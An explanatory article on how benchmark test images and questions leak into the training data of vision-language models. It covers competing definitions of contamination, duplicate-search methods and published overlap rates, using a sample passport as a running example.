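# Contamination of training data in tests of vision-language models that use well-known images

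## Vision-language models, their training images and their tests

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well one of these models reads identity documents. She gives it a picture of a sample passport that a government put on its website years ago, and asks for the holder's surname and the document number. The model gets both right. But other sites have copied the picture, some with the holder's name in the caption, and the developer trained the model on billions of pictures from the web. The evaluator cannot tell from the answers alone whether the model read them from the image or retained them from training.

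An evaluator who tests a model on a well-known image of a passport wants to know how well it will read a passport whose holder has never appeared online. The test is contaminated if the training data contained test material that can raise the model's score without raising the ability she is testing. How this happens depends on how developers build the models and where they get their images.

### An image encoder, a connector and a language model

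Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a small connector and a language model. The language model, which is the largest part, is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It cannot take in a picture directly, so the other two parts convert the picture into a form it accepts. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual process. The model cuts the image into a grid of small patches. The encoder, also a neural network, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the connector maps each list into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then takes these lists together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time.

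The encoder has normally been trained already, and one of the best known is OpenAI's CLIP. Such encoders learn from images with captions. Training adjusts the network until the numbers it produces for an image resemble those for its own caption more than those for other captions (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023, *DataComp*). OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web and has kept the collection private. When a vision-language model is built around CLIP, outsiders therefore cannot search the images its encoder was trained on.

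Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open language model, and named the result LLaVA. The connector is a single matrix *W*, which converts the encoder's output *Z* for a picture into the language model's input, *H* = *WZ*. In the first stage of training, they used 595,000 captioned images, asked for a short description of each and treated the caption as the right answer, changing only *W*. In the second stage, they used 158,000 examples of instructions with answers and adjusted both *W* and the language model. The encoder stayed fixed in both stages. The second-stage pictures came from COCO, a public collection of photographs. Text-only GPT models wrote the questions and answers from captions and the positions of objects, without receiving the pictures.

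Both stages push up the same quantity. For an answer made of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

*p*(answer | image, question) = *p*(*x*₁ | image, question) × *p*(*x*₂ | image, question, *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | image, question, *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that this product grows for the answers in the training data. If one training picture is a passport, the product can grow because the model gets better at reading print, or because the weights come to link that one picture to that one name. Both kinds of growth count equally in the formula, which is the underlying cause of the evaluator's difficulty.

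*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) still describes the three-part design, trained in the same two stages, as the prevalent one, though large developers have extended the training considerably. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba first trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens. It then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more, with a further 100 billion for very long documents and videos. After this pre-training, the team fine-tuned the model on about 1.2 million examples of instructions and answers, trained it on the outputs of a stronger model, and finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

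The Qwen team's data contained captioned images from the web, three million PDF files from a public web archive, and several public image collections, including COCO. The team also had another model rewrite the web captions in more detail, so a scan with a two-word caption online can enter training with a much fuller description.

### Models trained on images and text from the start

LLaVA's makers added vision to a finished language model. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call this late fusion, as opposed to early fusion, which mixes images with text from the first step of training. In experiments with models of up to 3.5 billion parameters (weights), they found that early fusion becomes the more attractive choice as models grow. Commercial practice has been moving the same way. In its February 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud describes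 the successor to Qwen3-VL as "natively multimodal via early text-vision fusion".

Researchers define "early fusion" differently. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, applies the term to Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Gemini because vision was part of their training from the beginning. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for models without a separate encoder, and so puts Kimi K2.5 in an intermediate category. According to that paper, designs with an image encoder are still dominant among models that interpret images.

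For contamination, what matters more than the label is which parts of the data a model learns to predict. In the form of early fusion that *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines, images and text alternate in one long sequence, but only the text tokens count towards the training objective. A picture leaves its mark through the words around it. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, took another route with their Swiss model. They convert every image into tokens from a fixed list of 131,072 image codes, and the model learns to predict these codes just as it predicts words. One stage of the training uses pictures with no captions at all, so a passport page could leave a direct trace in the weights even if no one had ever written a word about it. (Apertus 1.5 also shows how the two definitions come apart, since it has no separate encoder but grew out of a finished text model.)

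### How web pictures become training data

Companies often keep their training data private, so the process is easiest to see in a public collection. Gadre and colleagues assembled CommonPool as raw material for research on datasets. At its release, it was the largest public set of images with text. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) later retraced how it was built in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

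The source was Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives copies of web pages. A web page refers to an image by its address, often with "alt-text", a description for visitors who cannot see the picture. The curators collected every image address that had alt-text in the snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and used the alt-text as the caption. They then downloaded as many of the images as they could and filtered the result.

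| Step | Image-caption pairs |
|---|---|
| Addresses with captions, after removal of exact repeats | about 88 billion |
| Downloads attempted | about 40 billion |
| Images obtained | about 16.8 billion |
| Left after filtering of sexually explicit, obscene or threatening material | about 13.6 billion |
| Left after removal of near-duplicates of the evaluation images | about 13.1 billion |
| Random sample that became CommonPool | 12.8 billion |

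Software sorted the pictures, since no team could look through billions of them. It removed exact repeats by comparing web addresses and captions, so a well-known picture that a hundred websites had copied could enter the dataset a hundred times. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that such duplicates probably remain.

Gadre and colleagues planned to score models on 38 tasks of their own choosing, so they carefully decontaminated the collection by removing near-duplicates of the test images for those tasks. Near-duplicates are copies that differ only by cropping, resizing, compression or similar edits. This removal did not protect any other benchmark, including one built in 2025 from pictures already online in 2019. For example, it would not have removed a sample passport on a government website, and Hong and colleagues did find passport numbers in the collection.

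An image's presence in CommonPool also does not prove that a given model trained on it. The curators published image addresses and captions, and users must download the images themselves, so two teams that start a year apart can end up with different images under the same dataset name. The curators also expect users to filter the pool further. The best training set that Gadre and colleagues drew from it had only 1.4 billion pairs and produced better models than the whole pool did. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any widely used commercial model had trained on CommonPool. The dataset is useful here as an example of how an image can get from a web page into a training set without anyone deciding to include it.

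### What a benchmark score is for

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that developers use to compare models. For a vision-language model, each item consists of an image, a question and the correct answer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* sorts the usual image benchmarks into four groups, which test general perception, knowledge (through science and mathematics problems with figures), the reading of text and charts (including questions about scanned documents), and visual tasks such as counting and judging spatial relations. The passport test would belong with the scanned documents.

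The common measure is accuracy, the share of test items a model answers correctly. Developers publish these scores side by side, and the gaps are often small. In Alibaba Cloud's table, Qwen3.5 scores 83.9% on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday visual questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each score 83.3%. On a test of 1,000 items, that lead would amount to six answers, and a handful of remembered pictures would be enough to reverse it.

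Those 1,000 pictures stand in for all the pictures that users will submit, much as the respondents to an opinion poll stand in for the voters. If the pictures are a random sample of that larger population, the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* pictures is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which shrinks as the test gets longer. For an accuracy of 82% on 1,000 pictures, it is about 1.2 percentage points.

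The comparison with a poll holds only while the model is in the same position towards the test pictures as towards the future ones, which it will be meeting for the first time. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the items is familiar from training, and that the model gets a share *a* of the familiar items right but only a share *b* of the new ones. Its score is then

*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

and the score exceeds its accuracy on new pictures by *f*(*a* − *b*). With a fifth of the items familiar, 95% accuracy on those and 75% on the rest, the published figure would be 79%, four points too high. A longer test with the same share of familiar pictures would be wrong by the same four points, only with a smaller standard error to make it look exact. The evaluator sees the 79% and has no direct way to find *f*.

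Gadre and colleagues added three secret test sets to their public ones and promised to release them after a year. They said they wanted to guard against overfitting, which occurs when a system fits a particular test so closely that its results no longer carry over to other data.

### Where test material can enter

Developers train these models in stages, so test material can enter the training data at several points. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the stages as follows.

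- **Text pre-training.** The language model's text may already include the wording of benchmark questions, before any image is involved. For the passport, a web page that describes the sample document and gives the holder's name would be enough to put the answer within reach.
- **Image-text training.** The large mixed collections from the web may hold the test picture itself, with whatever caption or surrounding text it had online.
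- **Fine-tuning.** Developers often add question-and-answer sets made for research, including the training portions of benchmarks. These can resemble the test items closely in both pictures and phrasing.

If a model trains on images and text together from the start, its first stage of training may already include complete test items, each with its picture, question and answer. The image encoder's own training is another possible source of contamination. LLaVA uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder with its weights unchanged, so inspecting every example that Liu and colleagues used to train LLaVA would not reveal what was in the 400 million pictures used to train the encoder.

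How thoroughly an evaluator can check for contamination depends on what the developer discloses. Xu and colleagues published a list of all the datasets used to train Apertus 1.5. Each is open for download, so someone with enough storage could search them for the passport. If the developer discloses nothing, the evaluator can only examine the model's answers.

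## What counts as contamination by a test image

Suppose the developer opens its training data after all, and the evaluator finds the sample passport there, slightly cropped compared with her copy and captioned "Travel documents through the years". Researchers would disagree about whether this is contamination. Some look for the benchmark's question in the training data, some for the picture, and some for both together. Others check whether the model's score is higher than it should be.

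### Matching the question or the picture

Song and colleagues write a test item as (*x*, *i*, *y*), where *x* is the question text, *i* the image and *y* the correct answer. They define contamination as unimodal when *x* appears in the text used to train the language model, with or without *y*, and as cross-modal when *x* and *i* appear together in the image-text data, again with or without *y*. Both definitions require the question, so neither covers a test image that entered training without it, even if its caption reveals the answer.

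In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use CLIP to compare test images with training images. They count a similarity above 0.9 as a match, which they call image-only contamination. If GPT-4 can also infer the answer directly from the matching training image's caption, they call it image-text contamination. The benchmark's question need not appear in the training data. The evaluator's find therefore counts as image-only contamination under their definition, but not as contamination under Song and colleagues' definition.

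Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, prefer the word "leakage" and sort it along three dimensions:

- **Modality.** Leakage is image-only if the picture was in training without its annotations, and full if the annotations were there too.
- **Coverage.** It is intra-dataset if the training and test portions of one dataset share the picture, and inter-dataset if the picture turns up in some other training collection.
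- **Degree.** It is hard if the two images are identical, and soft if they are nearly so.

The passport is a case of image-only, inter-dataset, soft leakage. Coverage (whether the leakage is within one dataset or between two) matters most when evaluators compare models, because inter-dataset leakage helps only the models trained on the other dataset.

For Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, "degree" means something else, namely how often the model met an item. If training makes *n* passes over a dataset *D*, the degree for item *x* is

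deg(*x*) = (number of entries in *D* equal to *x*) × *n*

An item with a hundred copies in the data has a degree of 200 after two passes over that data. Park and colleagues assume that a higher degree makes memorisation more likely, though not in strict proportion. Taken literally, the formula counts only exact matches, so the evaluator's cropped file would not increase the degree.

### The joint image-and-text rule

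A developer who cleans training data has to turn a definition into a decision to keep or delete. DatologyAI (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, treats a training example *t* as contaminated by a test item *e* only if two conditions hold together:

sim(*t*, *e*) ≥ 0.95 and *C*(*e* → *t*) ≥ 0.8

Here sim is the similarity of the two pictures according to an image encoder called DINOv2, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. *C* measures the overlap in text:

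*C*(*e* → *t*) = |*N*(*e*) ∩ *N*(*t*)| / |*N*(*e*)|

*N* is the set of all runs of four consecutive words in a question joined to its answer, or of three words if the test item has fewer than ten words. *C* is the share of the test item's runs that also appear in the training text. The denominator counts only the test item's runs, so a question still scores high when the training text surrounds it with a long explanation.

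DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, argues that matching on either the text or the image alone is misleading. The question "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts, so matching on text alone would remove ordinary training data. Researchers also often write new questions for existing images, and matching on the image alone would remove these examples. The company keeps test images that are paired with different questions and answers because it considers them a valid source of learning. For benchmarks whose text doesn't help with matching, such as those that ask a model to locate an object, it compares only the images, at a much stricter threshold of 0.995.

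*FineVision* (2025) describes an open training collection and flags images in it that resemble test images from 66 benchmarks. It leaves those images in the released collection because a visual match is "not a definitive indicator" of contamination.

An older objection to this view is that the same picture with a different question may still teach the model what the picture contains. Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, give the example of a photograph that appears in training with the phrase "blue striped ball". A model could then have an unfair advantage on the test question "What color is the striped ball?" about the same photograph. Lu and colleagues were combining twelve datasets, many of them built on the same pictures, and they removed every test image from the training portions of all twelve. This reduced the training data by about 11% on average. The pre-training data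 for *UNITER* (2019), another early model of images and text, likewise excluded all the pictures from its evaluation tasks.

The objection is stronger for documents than for photographs of balls. A training example might ask for a full transcription of the sample passport and supply it. The model would then be trained on every field of the document, but the joint rule would probably keep the example because it shares few runs of words with the test question and its short answer.

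One low estimate of how much a test picture helps without its question comes from *Reversible Column Networks* (2022), which reports about 1,200 duplicates of test pictures in the training data for an image classifier. Leaving the duplicates in raised accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark by less than 0.1%, which the paper attributes to their having no true labels. If each duplicate matches a different one of the 50,000 test pictures, the familiar fraction *f* is 2.4%, and an overall gain of 0.1 points would correspond to a gain of about four points on those pictures. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the picture alone, but not a moderate one.

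Ramos and colleagues found a wider gap with OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on a web collection called LAION. It correctly classified 60.2% of the ImageNet pictures that had an identical copy in LAION and 54.2% of the rest. When they compared pictures that had a near-identical copy with those that didn't, the figures were 67.7% and 53.5%. The gap can't be attributed to the pictures alone, because LAION's pictures come with captions, and a caption that names the object gives the answer. Oddly, the gap was also larger for near-identical copies than for identical ones. Pictures that circulate widely may simply be easier to classify.

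### Five hard cases

The definitions differ on which kinds of material found in a search of web data count as contamination. In each row below, the test item is the picture of the sample passport with the question "What is the document number?"

| Found in the training data | Unimodal or cross-modal? | Image-only or image-text? | Which leakage? | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped copy, with the test question and answer | Cross-modal, if a crop counts as the same image | Image-text, if similarity is above 0.9 | Full and soft, if similarity is at least 0.95 | Remove, if similarity is at least 0.95 |
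| New photograph of the same passport, without a useful caption | Neither | Image-only, if similarity is above 0.9 | Image-only and soft, if similarity is at least 0.95 | Keep |
| Same picture, unrelated caption | Neither | Image-only | Image-only and hard | Keep |
| Same picture, caption that states the number | Neither | Image-text | Image-only and hard, on a strict reading | Keep |
| Encyclopedia text about the document, no picture | Neither, unless it contains the question | Neither | None | Keep |

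**A cropped copy** is meant to count whenever a similarity score is used, but the threshold determines whether it is caught. Ramos and colleagues tested theirs on photographs that they had flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured. At 0.95, it caught only 16% of the altered copies. They had set it high so that almost no unrelated pair would pass. A light crop is probably more likely to be caught than a picture with inverted colours, but many real copies will be missed. Gadre and colleagues wanted to catch as many copies as they could without discarding too many other pictures. They chose a threshold of about 0.604, which also caught copies with overlays, altered colours or artistic effects. The two thresholds are not on the same scale because they belong to different encoders, so readers need to know which encoder was used to interpret a figure such as "similarity above 0.9".

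Exact matching misses near-duplicates of test images. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that dataset builders usually removed only pixel-for-pixel duplicates, and that near-duplicates of test images remained in the training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two widely used collections of small images.

**A new photograph of the same object** can reveal the answer to some questions but not others. Many of the soft matches that Ramos and colleagues found show the same person or object in a different pose. If the question is which way a dog is facing, an earlier photograph of the dog doesn't help. But a second photograph of the sample passport contains the same number as the first, even if the angle is so different that no threshold would match the two. Checking for contamination by documents therefore requires searching for the printed text as well as for matching pictures.

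The evaluator found **the same picture with an unrelated caption**. If a model learns to predict only the words around a picture, a caption about travel gives it little reason to link this page to this number. Apertus 1.5 also learns to predict the image codes, so it could learn the page without any caption. *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that even models trained on image-caption pairs can retain objects from a training picture that its caption does not mention. This may not extend to a string of digits, which is much more detailed information than an object.

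**A caption that happens to state the answer** is the case that the joint rule handles worst. If the document number is "X0001234", the question and answer together have six words, which make four runs of three. A caption such as "Sample passport, document number X0001234" shares at most one of those runs, so *C* is 0.25 at best. DatologyAI adjusts the text threshold for individual benchmarks, but the lowest value it tried was 0.4, so the example would stay in the training data with the answer attached. The company designed its rule for collections made up largely of questions and answers, where a leaked item normally includes its question. For captions from the web, Yang and colleagues have a better test, which checks whether the answer follows from the text, however the text is worded.

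An encyclopedia article about a famous picture fits none of the definitions in the table, because it contains neither the image nor the question. It can still count as contamination under the definitions in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). That paper calls contamination direct if the test item itself reached the training data in any form, and derivative if only the item's source material did. Its criterion is whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. If the question writer worked from the encyclopedia article, secrecy would not have prevented it, so the contamination is derivative.

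Angulo and colleagues add a condition missing from the other definitions. They count earlier access to material as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score by means other than the ability the test is meant to measure. The same article is therefore fair preparation for an art history test but contaminates a test of visual perception.

### The argument in four premises

Any model that does better than chance owes this to something in its training data, as *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out, and not all of that is contamination. To get from a match in the data to a spoiled test takes an argument with four premises:

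1. The test material was in the training data.
2. The model retained it.
3. The model uses what it retained to answer this question.
4. The help does not extend to images that the model has not met.

If all four premises hold and the retained answer is right, the model is more accurate on familiar items than on new ones, and the published score is too high. Each premise can fail separately, and refuting each one takes different evidence. Most of the definitions above concern only whether the material was in the training data.

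A search of all the training data that found no copy, no near-duplicate and no text with the answer would refute the claim that the test material was in training. So would proof that the document was created after data collection ended, though a new photograph of an old passport would not be enough. The search has to cover every stage of training, because the language model may have memorised material before it was connected to images, and DatologyAI concedes that its filter cannot remove this. A test can also be contaminated if a model with web access looks up the answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues class this as "acquired" contamination, and no search of the training data would reveal it.

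A model trained on billions of pictures may retain nothing of one that appeared only once. The direct test is to train a second model in the same way but without that picture. If the second model does just as well on it, the first did not need to have memorised it. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes an experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues based on this comparison. They gave CLIP a training caption, found the public images that the model placed closest to it, and used these to infer which objects were in the original training picture. A model might get such objects right only because they usually appear together, as tables and chairs do. They therefore repeated the procedure with a reference model that had not been trained on that caption and picture, and counted only the gap between the two models as memorisation. Outsiders cannot run this test on a commercial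 model because they cannot carry out the second training run.

A model may have retained the passport number and still read it off the page. An evaluator can check whether the model used the retained number by changing the digits in the picture. If the model reports the new number, it was not relying on the old one, at least for that image. The altered print must be as hard to read as the original, because a model might rely on memory only where the print is blurred. The evaluator could also ask about something that the retained material does not contain, such as a stain on the page.

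Ramos and colleagues found the altered answer occurring naturally in ImageNet. Some pictures appear in both its training and test sets, nearly always with different labels. A standard classifier, ResNet50, labeled 80.4% of the whole test set correctly but only 29.2% of the duplicates whose labels differed. It had apparently learned the training labels and repeated them, though some of these pictures may show two things and deserve both labels, which would account for part of the drop. Contamination lowered the score here, so a definition that mentions only inflated scores is too narrow.

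Leaked test items can also affect a model without raising its score. Park and colleagues mixed the RealWorldQA items into 665,000 other training examples and trained LLaVA on them for one pass. On the 440 original items they kept for the comparison, the contaminated model scored 51.8% and a clean one scored 52.1%. On versions with altered pictures and new answers, the contaminated model scored 50.0% and the clean one 56.4%, a difference of 28 answers. A search of the training data would have found the contamination, but the published score would have been about right.

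**Limited help.** A model retains and uses almost everything it learns from a picture, and this is harmless if it helps equally with new pictures. An evaluator could refute the last premise, that the help is limited to familiar images, by collecting new images of the same kind and difficulty and finding that the model does as well on them.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, who work on text models, make this comparison the definition of contamination and drop the question of how it came about. For them, a model *M* is contaminated on a benchmark *D* by more than δ if

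*S*_D(*M*) − *H*(*S*_ref(*M*)) > δ

where *S*_D is its score on the benchmark and *S*_ref its score on a similar reference benchmark. The function *H*, which they estimate from other models, converts a reference score into the score one would expect on *D*, so a difference in difficulty does not pass for contamination. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%, an excess of 35 points.

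The choice of reference benchmark determines how broadly the help a model got from its training data must carry over to other items. Dekoninck and colleagues use reworded versions of the same items, new items of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same task. They consider contamination most severe if a model fails when only the wording changes, and mildest if it fails only on the different benchmark. For the passport, the counterparts would be a new photograph of the same sample, a sample with another holder, and a separate test of document reading.

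Training on test items can improve a model's accuracy on those items alone or also on other items in the same benchmark. When Park and colleagues trained LLaVA for one pass directly on items from the MMStar benchmark, its accuracy on them rose from 37.8% to 52.5%, but its accuracy on altered versions of the same pictures fell from 69.3% to 44.2%. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) trained text models on reworded benchmark items with equivalent content. Accuracy on held-out items from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 points, but the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks.

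A model could learn the holder's name and number from an image of a passport, but these help only with that document. It could also learn where the number appears on the page, which helps with every passport of that design, including those of people who have never appeared online. Knowing the layout is part of the ability the evaluator is testing if she wants to know how well the model reads that country's passports. But it makes the score too high if she wants to know how well the model would read a design it has never seen.

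## How much test imagery has been found in training data

To learn whether a test picture was in the training data, a researcher has to compare it with every training picture. The 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet and the 407 million pictures of LAION make about 20 trillion pairs, too many to compare pixel by pixel. Practical methods therefore first reduce each picture to a shorter representation. The details a method discards determine which copies it misses and which unrelated pictures it reports as copies.

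### How researchers search for overlap

The simplest method is an exact hash, a short code computed from the picture. Identical pictures always get the same code, and changing one pixel produces a completely different one. If the program hashes the decoded pixels instead of the file, renaming the file doesn't change the code. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) applied this method to public collections of leaf photographs and found that one collection contained all of another. This partly explained why models trained on some of these collections had scored almost perfectly on others. An exact hash would miss a full copy of the passport if someone had saved it again with stronger compression.

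A perceptual hash summarises a picture's coarse pattern of light and dark, commonly in 64 bits after shrinking the picture and removing the colour. The number of bits that differ between two hashes, called the Hamming distance, measures how different the pictures are. *ReVA* (2026), which describes a visual assistant, compared 558,128 training pictures with two collections of photographs and flagged pairs whose hashes differed by at most four bits. Every flagged pair was a false match.

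Perceptual hashing can also miss duplicates. *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of three-dimensional medical scans from 253 public datasets, reports 118,487 pairs of duplicates, but perceptual hashing found only 56,051 of them. The researchers found the rest by adapting the search to particular datasets or tracing overlaps by hand. In total, 136 of the 253 datasets overlapped at least partly with another.

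Most of the recent searches for test pictures use embeddings, the lists of numbers that an image encoder produces. For two pictures with embeddings *u* and *v*, the usual score is the cosine similarity

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. For each test picture, the program retrieves the training picture with the highest score, its nearest neighbour. This can find resized, cropped or recoloured copies, but the encoder matters. Ramos and colleagues tried three encoders on altered photographs. DINOv2 coped best with changes of colour but did poorly on crops and rotations, the kinds of change they saw most often in real copies. They chose CLIP. DatologyAI uses DINOv2, so its search may be weak on cropped copies.

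Researchers can also search the training text for runs of words from the test questions and answers. *LMMs-Eval* (2024) compared both pictures and text for more than 20 benchmarks and found identical pictures, similar pictures, and question patterns that recurred with different pictures.

### DatologyAI's two-stage search

In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI applies its joint image-and-text rule in two stages. For each training example *t*, the program does the following:

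1. It finds the highest similarity between any picture in *t* and any test picture. If this is below 0.95, it keeps *t* and goes on to the next example.
2. Otherwise, it compares the text of *t* with the question and answer of every test item *e*. If *C*(*e* → *t*), the share of the test item's runs of words that also occur in *t*, reaches 0.8 for any item, it deletes *t*.

In symbols, the program deletes *t* if

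max over *e* of sim(*t*, *e*) ≥ 0.95 and max over *e*′ of *C*(*e*′ → *t*) ≥ 0.8

The items *e* and *e*′ can be different, so the program is stricter than the joint rule as written, which requires the image and text to match the same test item. DatologyAI compares the text with every item because several questions often share a picture, and the nearest picture may be paired with the wrong question. The program can therefore delete a training chart that looks like one test chart but has another's question, a false alarm that the company prefers to a missed leak.

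The length of the answer also matters. Suppose a test item shows an invoice and asks "What is the total amount due on this invoice?", with the answer "418.50". The question and answer together have ten words, which make seven runs of four, and six of those runs lie within the question. A training example with a similar-looking invoice and the same question therefore scores at least 6/7, or about 0.86, whatever its answer, and the program deletes it.

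Now suppose the question says "this unpaid invoice" and the answer is "418.50 euros". This gives nine runs, seven of them within the question. A training example with the same invoice and question might answer "The invoice comes to 418.50 euros". It would score 7/9, or 0.78, and stay in the training data. When DatologyAI adjusts the text threshold for a benchmark, it has a language model judge samples of the flagged pairs, which should correct some of these errors.

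The program flagged 0.19% of the training documents as overlapping with at least one of 62 evaluations. The largest shares overlapped with VQAv2 (0.071%), which asks questions about photographs, and MathVista (0.064%), which contains mathematics problems with figures. DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, accounted for 0.008%. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the paper argues that the company's curated data produce better models, so the company has an interest in showing that leaked test items do not explain the gains. But it applied the same search to the uncurated comparison data.

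The 0.19% is a share of the training documents, which makes it a poor measure of how much of a test has leaked. The uncurated collection has roughly ten million examples, so a benchmark of 1,000 items could be entirely included and make up only 0.01% of it.

### What developers disclose

Two recent reports on open language models also describe searches of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) focuses on the later part of pre-training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end. Its developers removed matches with any portion of their benchmarks, including the training portions, since they sometimes test on those too. They also report that the first version of their program failed on one benchmark because of a preprocessing error.

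*K2-Horizon* (2026) adapted the same program and searched all the model's training data for 208 benchmarks. It removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, so someone who tests the model on another benchmark cannot rely on the clean-up. The highest match rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents, and the paper notes that the search misses paraphrased and translated items. Both programs compare text, so neither would find a test picture that entered training without its question.

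Developers disclose overlap between training and test images in several ways. *ReVA* lists how many training pictures were removed at each stage and warns that some overlap may remain. *FineVision* provides its search program and embeddings of the test pictures from 66 benchmarks, so other developers can run the same search on their own data. OpenAI's CLIP paper reports the overlap with its test sets and the effect on scores, although the training pictures remained private. Overlap figures are more useful to an evaluator than a count of deleted items, because they show what share of each test was in the training data.

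### Rates for photographs and scanned documents

The highest published rates for general benchmarks come from Yang and colleagues. They searched for pictures from the popular benchmarks SEEDBench, MMBench and MME in three training sets: 100 million pictures from LAION, the web collection CC3M, and COCO with its captions. All three benchmarks had matches, and in the worst combination of benchmark and training set, 84.46% of the test pictures had one. The highest rate at which GPT-4 could also infer the answer from the matching picture's caption was 33.13%.

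A match here means a CLIP similarity above 0.9, which two different pictures can reach. CLIP was trained to place pictures close to their captions, so pictures that fit the same caption also tend to be close together. Pictures of two different people's passports could easily score above 0.9 if the passports have the same design. Ramos and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.98 before their validation test produced no false matches. The 84% is therefore the share of test pictures with a close lookalike in training, and the share with an actual copy could be much smaller. The 33% is more worrying, though a lookalike's caption can also contain an easy answer, such as the colour of a bus.

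Ramos and colleagues used stricter thresholds and covered 20 portions of seven datasets. They counted two images as identical if the pair scored at least 0.98, and as near-identical if it scored from 0.95 up to 0.98. Every benchmark had some matches in LAION.

| Benchmark | Test pictures with an identical or near-identical match in LAION |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
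| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

TextCaps took its pictures from OpenImages, so the two highest rates are not independent. The reported rates could be too low, because the thresholds miss most altered copies, or too high, because the matches include new poses of the same subject.

The amount of overlap found depends heavily on the search method. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP encoder to search LAION for near-duplicates of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, and found them for 0.14% of the pictures. Ramos and colleagues also used a CLIP encoder, on nearly the same collection, and found 271 identical and 2,281 near-identical matches, or about 5%. The two teams used different versions of CLIP and different definitions of a near-duplicate.

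Overlap also occurs within single datasets, where the curators had full control. Ramos and colleagues found it at low rates in all five datasets they could check. In ImageNet, 1.58% of validation images had an identical match in the training set, and 1.78% had a near-identical match.

The overlap can be far higher in scanned documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a widely used collection of scans in sixteen categories and reports that 35.2% of the test scans have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training portion. The rate is 82.2% for specifications, 68.8% for invoices and 58.2% for forms, but only 7.0% for emails and 4.0% for handwritten pages. The validation portion has almost the same overall rate, 35.4%, so the duplicates have to be removed, because dividing the collection differently would not help.

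The categories at the top of that list are mostly printed forms. Two invoices from one supplier share a letterhead, a table and most of what is printed on them, so some of the near-duplicates may have the same design but different amounts filled in. This difference hardly matters for a classifier that only has to recognise an invoice, but it matters for a model that has to read out the total.

### Two medical audits

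A high similarity score proved misleading in an audit of radiology and general medical questions. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared the pictures in three benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, a public archive of medical papers. To set a threshold, they measured how similar each of 5,000 of these figures was to its nearest neighbour among the rest. They flagged a test picture only if it was more similar to its closest figure than 99% of the sampled figures were to theirs. This required a cosine similarity above 0.982 with one encoder and 0.985 with another.

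With the first encoder, the program flagged 19.8% of the pictures in SLAKE-En, a set of questions about medical scans. With the second, it flagged 4.2%. Those are just 19 and 4 pictures. The team then looked at all 20 pictures flagged with either encoder, side by side with their matches. At most one was a possible duplicate. The others showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but differences in anatomy and dates made clear that they came from different patients.

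Xu, Wu and Ryu conclude that SLAKE-En and the medical papers draw on closely overlapping sources of images, and that the matches do not show that test images were memorised. The program flagged chest X-rays because hospitals take them in similar ways. It flagged none of 2,000 paintings, so it was not matching images indiscriminately. Passport pages are at least as uniform as chest X-rays, so an evaluator who used this method to search for her sample passport would probably also have to check the matches by eye. The team did not have radiologists confirm its judgements, but telling patients apart is easier than making a diagnosis.

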